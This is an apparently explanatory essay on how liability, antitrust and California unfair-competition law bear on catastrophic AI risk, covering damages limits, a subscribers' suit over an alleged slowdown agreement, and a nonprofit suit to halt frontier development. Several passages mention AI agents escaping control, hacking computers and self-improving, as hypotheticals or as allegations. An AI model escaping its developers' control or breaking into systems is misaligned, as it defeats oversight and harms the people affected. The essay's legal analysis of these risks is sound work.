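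Tort law generally compensates people for injuries, not for having been in danger. If a man plays Russian roulette on a sleeping friend and the gun doesn't fire, he may go to prison, but the friend will usually have no claim for damages. Likewise, if a developer takes a 1% chance of catastrophe and no catastrophe happens, it owes the public nothing, and no court has to decide whether the risk was acceptable.

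### Damages that nobody could pay

The threat of a lawsuit also gives a company too little reason to prevent the largest disasters, since the company cannot lose more than it has, and nobody could sue after a disaster that killed everyone. If the developer in the security example were worth $500 billion, its victims would recover at most 5% of their losses, and the $2 billion system would save the company only $500 million on average. Skipping the system would be cheaper for the company, even though a court would call this negligent.

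Compulsory insurance can help with disasters that are large but survivable. American reactor owners must buy insurance and, after a major accident, pay into a shared fund. Together, the insurance and the fund provide about $16 billion. The owners' liability ends there, and Congress would have to decide whether to pay the rest. Sharing the bill gives each owner a reason to care how safely the others run their plants. But a similar fund could not cover a $10 trillion loss.

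The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed making developers pay extra damages for smaller accidents that could have become catastrophes. Suppose that an AI agent escapes and causes $10 million of damage, and that such accidents are 1,000 times as likely as a $10 trillion disaster. The developer could afford to pay an extra $10 billion for each small accident, and its expected extra payments would then equal the expected harm from the disaster.

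Courts would probably resist an award of that size. The US Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages should rarely be more than nine times the compensation for the actual harm, which would allow only about $90 million here. Legislators could try to avoid this limit by creating a separate fine or tax. Judges or officials would also have to estimate how close the accident had come to a catastrophe, and experts already disagree about that risk by much more than a factor of ten. If a developer's first serious accident were the catastrophe itself, the developer would never pay the extra damages.

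### A lawsuit against slowing down

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI division and Google in a federal court in California. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. They argue that a slower race gives customers less for their money, as an agreement among airlines to delay buying better planes would.

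American antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Anthropic's decision to delay its own training would not break that rule if it acted independently, so the subscribers have to prove an agreement. They point to the public replies in which Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed Amodei's proposals on the day he published them. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* also describes the alleged agreement as public. The companies can answer that praising an essay does not commit them to anything, particularly since none of the replies set a date or a speed.

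If the companies had an agreement, they could not easily defend it by arguing that competition is dangerous. An engineers' association tried this defense in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). It had forbidden its members to compete on price, and claimed that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, because Congress had chosen competition and only Congress could make an exception. Companies may still agree on some technical safety standards, but a general agreement to develop AI more slowly looks more like the engineers' rule.

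This creates a problem for developers who believe they are in a stag hunt. Each may lawfully hold back alone and risk losing the race, but an agreement to hold back together could be illegal. Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" to cover some safety discussions. Altman thought the companies could begin without one. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would grant such powerful companies an exemption.

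The subscribers do not object to asking Congress for rules or an exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, says that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements among companies control its safety. On that point, he disputes who should decide how fast AI develops, not whether it should slow down. When Huamani reported on the suit, its allegations were unproven and the companies had not yet commented.

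### A lawsuit to stop development

On 12 November, four nonprofit groups, including Public Citizen, asked a state court in San Francisco to stop the same four companies and Meta from developing more advanced models. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies heavily on warnings by the companies' leaders, including Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly". It argues that the companies have "no realistic plan" to prevent further harm from their technology.

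The case rests on California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows courts to stop unlawful or unfair business practices. The complaint calls five practices unlawful, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026):

- recursive self-improvement
- developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence
- deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks
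- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control.

The groups also call the companies' conduct a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with the health, safety or comfort of the community. A factory that fills a town with smoke is a standard example. Nuisance law suits the groups' purpose because a court can order someone to stop a harmful activity before the damage gets worse.

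The hacking claim has the clearest basis, since real computer systems have been attacked and laws against unauthorised access already exist. But those laws often require intent, and the companies can say they did not intend their agents to break in. Showing that developing superintelligence is unlawful will be harder, because no statute bans it. A judge might also hesitate to halt an industry when elected legislators have considered the same dangers and chosen to require reports. The nonprofits reply that "no other industry" may regulate its own development of products this dangerous.

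No defendant had filed a response by 13 November, and Bot Mutiny found no ruling. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports two other attempts to restrict development. Florida has asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and eight other states want to stop OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models share human values. Florida's request was pending as of mid-November.

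If the subscribers and the nonprofits both won, the companies could not legally agree among themselves to slow down, and a court would order them to stop. These outcomes would be compatible because antitrust law restricts private agreements, and obeying a court order is not a private agreement.

### Who may bring a case

A court must decide whether the person suing has legal standing before it considers whether a company has broken the law. In federal court, that person must have suffered a concrete injury or face an imminent one. The defendant must have caused the injury, and the court must be able to remedy it. The rule keeps judges from deciding political arguments between people who have no personal stake in the result.

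The antitrust plaintiffs have a familiar kind of injury, since they pay for AI and claim to be getting less for their money. Someone who fears extinction has much more to lose but a weaker claim to legal standing, because the danger may not be imminent enough and judges are wary of complaints that almost everyone could bring. A widely shared injury can still count if it is concrete, as when pollution makes a whole city ill. But a person who faces a disputed chance of future harm may have to wait for better evidence, which could come too late to prevent the harm.

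The nonprofits chose a state court, where the federal rule does not apply, but California has its own requirements. Under the Unfair Competition Law, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property because of the challenged practice. The state's highest court ruled in 2023 that an organisation can meet this test if it diverts staff and resources to counter a practice that threatens its mission. The nonprofits could argue that AI incidents have forced them to do so. To sue for public nuisance, a private plaintiff normally needs a special injury that differs from everyone else's. The risk of human extinction is hard to present as a special injury because it threatens everyone in the same way. State attorneys general do not need to show a special injury, which gives suits like Florida's an advantage.

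Legal standing therefore depends on a person's injury and the type of claim, while standing in the moral sense concerns who may accept a risk for others. The subscribers may have legal standing to challenge a slowdown, but this would not entitle them to choose the speed of AI development for eight billion people. People whom a developer endangers may have a good moral complaint that no court will hear, and people not yet born cannot sue at all. If the judge in San Francisco dismisses the nonprofits' case because they lost no money, the ruling will mean only that those groups could not bring the claim, and will leave open whether the companies were entitled to accept the risk.
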